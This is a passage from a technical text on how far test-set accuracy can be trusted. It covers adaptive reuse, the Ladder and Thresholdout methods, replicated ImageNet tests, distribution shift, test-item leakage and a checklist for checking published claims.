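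The proof for the losses in bits also has a gap. In the paper, a network can set the smoothing share α separately for each token, so the loss range varies with the text, but the standard inequality needs ranges fixed in advance. Otherwise it can fail, as when a gambler stops betting after a lucky streak and holds a total that is large compared with the stakes so far. Repairing the proof should add only a small logarithmic term. The certificates for the error rate are unaffected because the range there is always 1.

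### Many networks, one test set

If k networks are fixed before anyone draws the test set, a union bound replaces ln(2/δ) with ln(2k/δ). With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, testing 1,000 networks instead of one widens the tolerance from 0.0136 to 0.0230. The bound then holds for all 1,000 at once, including the one that scores best.

The formula fails once test scores influence the next network. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that needs no machine learning. Someone submits random lists of yes-or-no labels, keeps those that score at least 50%, and submits their majority vote. The kept lists agree with the hidden labels slightly more often than chance on average, and the vote combines these small advantages. With 10,000 test examples and 1,000 random lists, a normal approximation gives the vote an accuracy of about 57% on the test set, compared with 50% on new examples.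 This 7-point gap is three times the tolerance for 1,000 fixed networks, although the attacker submitted only 1,001 lists.

The union bound has to cover every network that could have appeared, not just those that did. When a developer chooses each network based on earlier scores, each possible sequence of scores can lead to a different next network. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) state in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that if b bits describe all the feedback, at most 2^b networks are possible. Ten pass-or-fail answers therefore allow at most 1,024 networks, so the bound is about the same as for 1,000 networks fixed in advance. An exact score on 10,000 examples can take 10,001 values, so 1,000 exact scores allow 10,001^1,000 sequences, and the tolerance rises to 0.68.

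Dwork and colleagues also show how an ordinary-looking analysis can overfit a reused test set. They generated 10,000 training and 10,000 test examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by coin toss. The analyst kept the attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets, then combined the 500 most strongly correlated into a classifier. Its test accuracy was above 63%, although no classifier can have a true accuracy above 50% on such labels.

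Their remedy, Thresholdout, releases as little as possible about the test set:

1. For each network, compare its average loss on the training set and on the test set.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold plus some random noise, release only the training figure.
3. Otherwise release the test figure with noise added, and take one unit from a fixed budget.
4. Stop answering when the budget runs out.

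The noise makes the answers nearly as likely under any test set that differs in one example, a property known as differential privacy. The answers therefore reveal little about the sample. The required sample grows with the logarithm of the number of networks, provided few of them overfit, but the constants are large. For 1,000 networks, a budget of ten, a tolerance of 0.05 and δ = 0.05, the theorem requires about 69 million examples. Using a fresh test set of 2,120 examples for every network would require 2.1 million. Dwork and colleagues do not intend the theorem's settings for direct use, and with looser settings the method prevented overfitting in their experiment on 10,000 examples.

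### Releasing only real improvements

A competition needs an accurate score only for the best submission so far, and Blum and Hardt's Ladder method relies on this. It compares each new network's test loss with the best loss released so far. If the new loss is lower by more than a step η, the method releases it, rounded to a multiple of η. Otherwise, it releases the previous best loss again.

Since losses lie between 0 and 1, the released loss can improve only about 1/η times. Recording when it improved and its new value each time takes few bits, so the union bound covers far fewer networks. The table compares tolerances for 10,000 test examples, 1,000 submissions and δ = 0.05.

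| Feedback to the developers | Tolerance |
|---|---|
| None until all networks are fixed | 0.023 |
| The Ladder, with the best step (about 0.055) | 0.16 |
| Pass or fail for each network | 0.19 |
| Exact score for each network | 0.68 |

The Ladder's tolerance, ε, applies only to the best loss so far. The method needs about 350,000 examples to reach a tolerance of 0.05. Its sample size grows as 1/ε³ instead of 1/ε², because a smaller step also permits more releases. Blum and Hardt's lower bound grows as 1/ε², so they leave open whether the extra factor of 1/ε is necessary. The method is weaker when participants have several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) puts the sample size at order M/ε³ for M accounts, up to logarithmic factors.

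On 1,785 real submissions to a photo-quality contest on Kaggle, a competition platform, the Ladder and the ordinary leaderboard produced nearly the same ranking. Little overfitting had occurred, so the comparison mainly shows that the Ladder does no harm. Blum and Hardt suggest that overfitting is often mild because people who react only to clear improvements over the previous best are in effect running the Ladder themselves.

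That explanation is weaker when a benchmark has many criteria, because a network can be best on some weighting of them without being best overall. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, prove that the required test set size still grows like ln k for a fixed number of criteria, but grows like √k once the number of criteria is of order ln k. They then attacked snapshots of four language-model benchmarks by submitting thousands of random routers, programs that send each question to one of two models. When the feedback showed the task scores of each router that no earlier one had beaten on all tasks, the final router ranked first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones in 95% of trials, compared with 49% when the feedback showed a single overall score. They leave open how often this happens in normal development.

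### Replicated test sets

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked whether ten years of shared use had made the standard image benchmarks unreliable. They built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet from the same sources, following the original instructions. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The best ImageNet model went from 82.9% to 72.2%, a drop about eight times the Hoeffding tolerance for 10,000 images.

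Recht and colleagues split the drop in accuracy on the new test sets into three parts: adaptation to the old test set, a difference between the two distributions, and sampling error. Sampling error is only about one point. If adaptation were the main cause, newer models should lose more because they have had more tuning, but they lost less. Each extra point on the old test set corresponded to 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.1 on the new ImageNet set, and the models' ranking hardly changed. Keeping only the easiest new images also recovered almost the original ImageNet accuracies. The most likely cause is therefore that the new images were slightly harder. The comparison between models can't rule out a loss from adaptation that affected all of them equally, but the result for the easiest images makes a large one implausible.

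Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) measured the effect of test-set tuning more directly in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*. They trained 36,000 models and chose among 30 random training configurations, once by validation score and once by test score. Choosing by test score raised the reported accuracy by 0.08 to 0.18 points on CIFAR-10 and by up to 2.8 points on a language task with only 2,767 examples in total. Tuning all 40 models in a ranking on the test set made only two pairs of neighbours swap places. On an independent set of CIFAR-10 images, the two ways of choosing gave the same accuracy within noise.

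This is good evidence that picking the best of a few dozen configurations inflates test accuracy only slightly, but it does not test adaptive reuse. Random search draws configurations without looking at earlier scores, so the 30 networks count as fixed with respect to the test set. For 30 fixed networks, the formula with ln(2k/δ) already gives a tolerance only 39% wider than for a single network at δ = 0.05. Fregonara and colleagues acknowledge that searches guided by earlier scores could inflate accuracy more.

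### When the data in use are different

Distribution shift is a separate problem, and collecting more of the same data does not reduce it. Suppose a photo classifier errs on 3% of 10,000 test photographs, and after release a tenth of the photographs come from a new country, where it errs on 40%. Its error rate in use is then about 0.9 · 3% + 0.1 · 40% = 6.7%. Testing on a million more photographs from the original source would only narrow the confidence interval around 3%.

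If the loss range is B and no event's probability differs by more than t between the two distributions, the population losses differ by at most tB. But t is hard to determine. Recht and colleagues tried hard to reproduce a test set's distribution, and accuracy on their new test set still differed by more than ten percentage points.

A small labelled sample from the new source is a reliable way to handle shifted data. Zhu and colleagues note that if the model was chosen independently of that sample, the bound needs only a Hoeffding term and no term for the model's file size. Estimating the new error rate to within five percentage points with 95% confidence then takes 738 labelled photographs, however the network was trained.

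Without new labels, we can reweight the old examples if we know how much more common each type is in the new source. Multiplying each loss by that ratio gives the right average, but the range of the weighted losses grows with the largest ratio. If some photographs are five times as common in the new source, Hoeffding's formula requires 25 times as many examples for the same guarantee. Reweighting cannot help with photographs that never occurred in the old source.

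### Leaked test items

A test item in the training data breaks the requirement that the network be fixed independently of the sample. Unlike reuse, this leakage can happen without anyone looking at a score. Allouah and Duchi point out that keeping a test set hidden prevents leakage but not overfitting through scores.

Suppose a language model's true error rate on a type of question is 40%, and it has memorised the answers to a fifth of a 1,000-question test. Its measured error rate is 32%. The Hoeffding tolerance is 4.3 points, so the interval around 32% excludes the true rate. With 100,000 questions from the same leaked source, the measured rate is still 32% but the tolerance shrinks to 0.43 points, which makes the wrong estimate look more certain.

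One check for leakage is to write new questions after the model's release and compare its scores on the old and new sets. Each set needs about 1,370 questions for a measured difference of 8 points to exceed the combined tolerances at δ = 0.05. Even then, the new questions may be harder, as the new ImageNet photographs were. Running several models on both sets helps separate the two causes, because harder questions should lower every model's score, while leakage should produce the largest drops in models that saw the old questions.

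### A checklist for a published claim

1. Find the unit of sampling. Count documents, problems, patients or bursts, whichever the collector drew separately. If the claim counts tokens by a martingale argument, it covers only the contexts that occurred.
2. Identify the network. A guarantee for a compressed, smoothed or randomised version does not automatically cover the one in use.
3. Write down the loss and its full range B, then recompute the tolerance. Check whether it is one-sided or two-sided and whether ε is on the same scale as the loss.
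4. Ask how the network depends on the sample. A network fixed in advance needs only ln(2/δ), the best of k fixed networks needs ln(2k/δ), and one trained on the sample needs a charge for its description or its class.
5. Ask who saw scores on this sample, how many, and what they changed afterwards. If nobody kept a record, a fresh test set is safer than any correction.
6. Compare the date of the test items with the date of the training data, including the data for any pretrained model.
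7. Compare the source of the examples with the place of use. If they differ, look for a labelled sample from the place of use.
8. Compare the result with guessing and with a plain test on the same number of fresh examples.

Suppose a company claims that its model answers 90% of questions correctly, within 0.3 points at 95% confidence, based on 250,000 answers. If those answers are 50 attempts at each of 5,000 questions, the tolerance is 1.9 points. If the questions also come in groups of ten about the same passage, there are only 500 independent passages, and the tolerance is 6.1 points. If the company also chose the model as the best of 20 on these same questions, the tolerance rises to 8.2 points, even if all 20 were fixed beforehand. The company can then claim only an accuracy between about 82% and 98%, provided that none of the questions were in the training data and that users ask similar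 ones.
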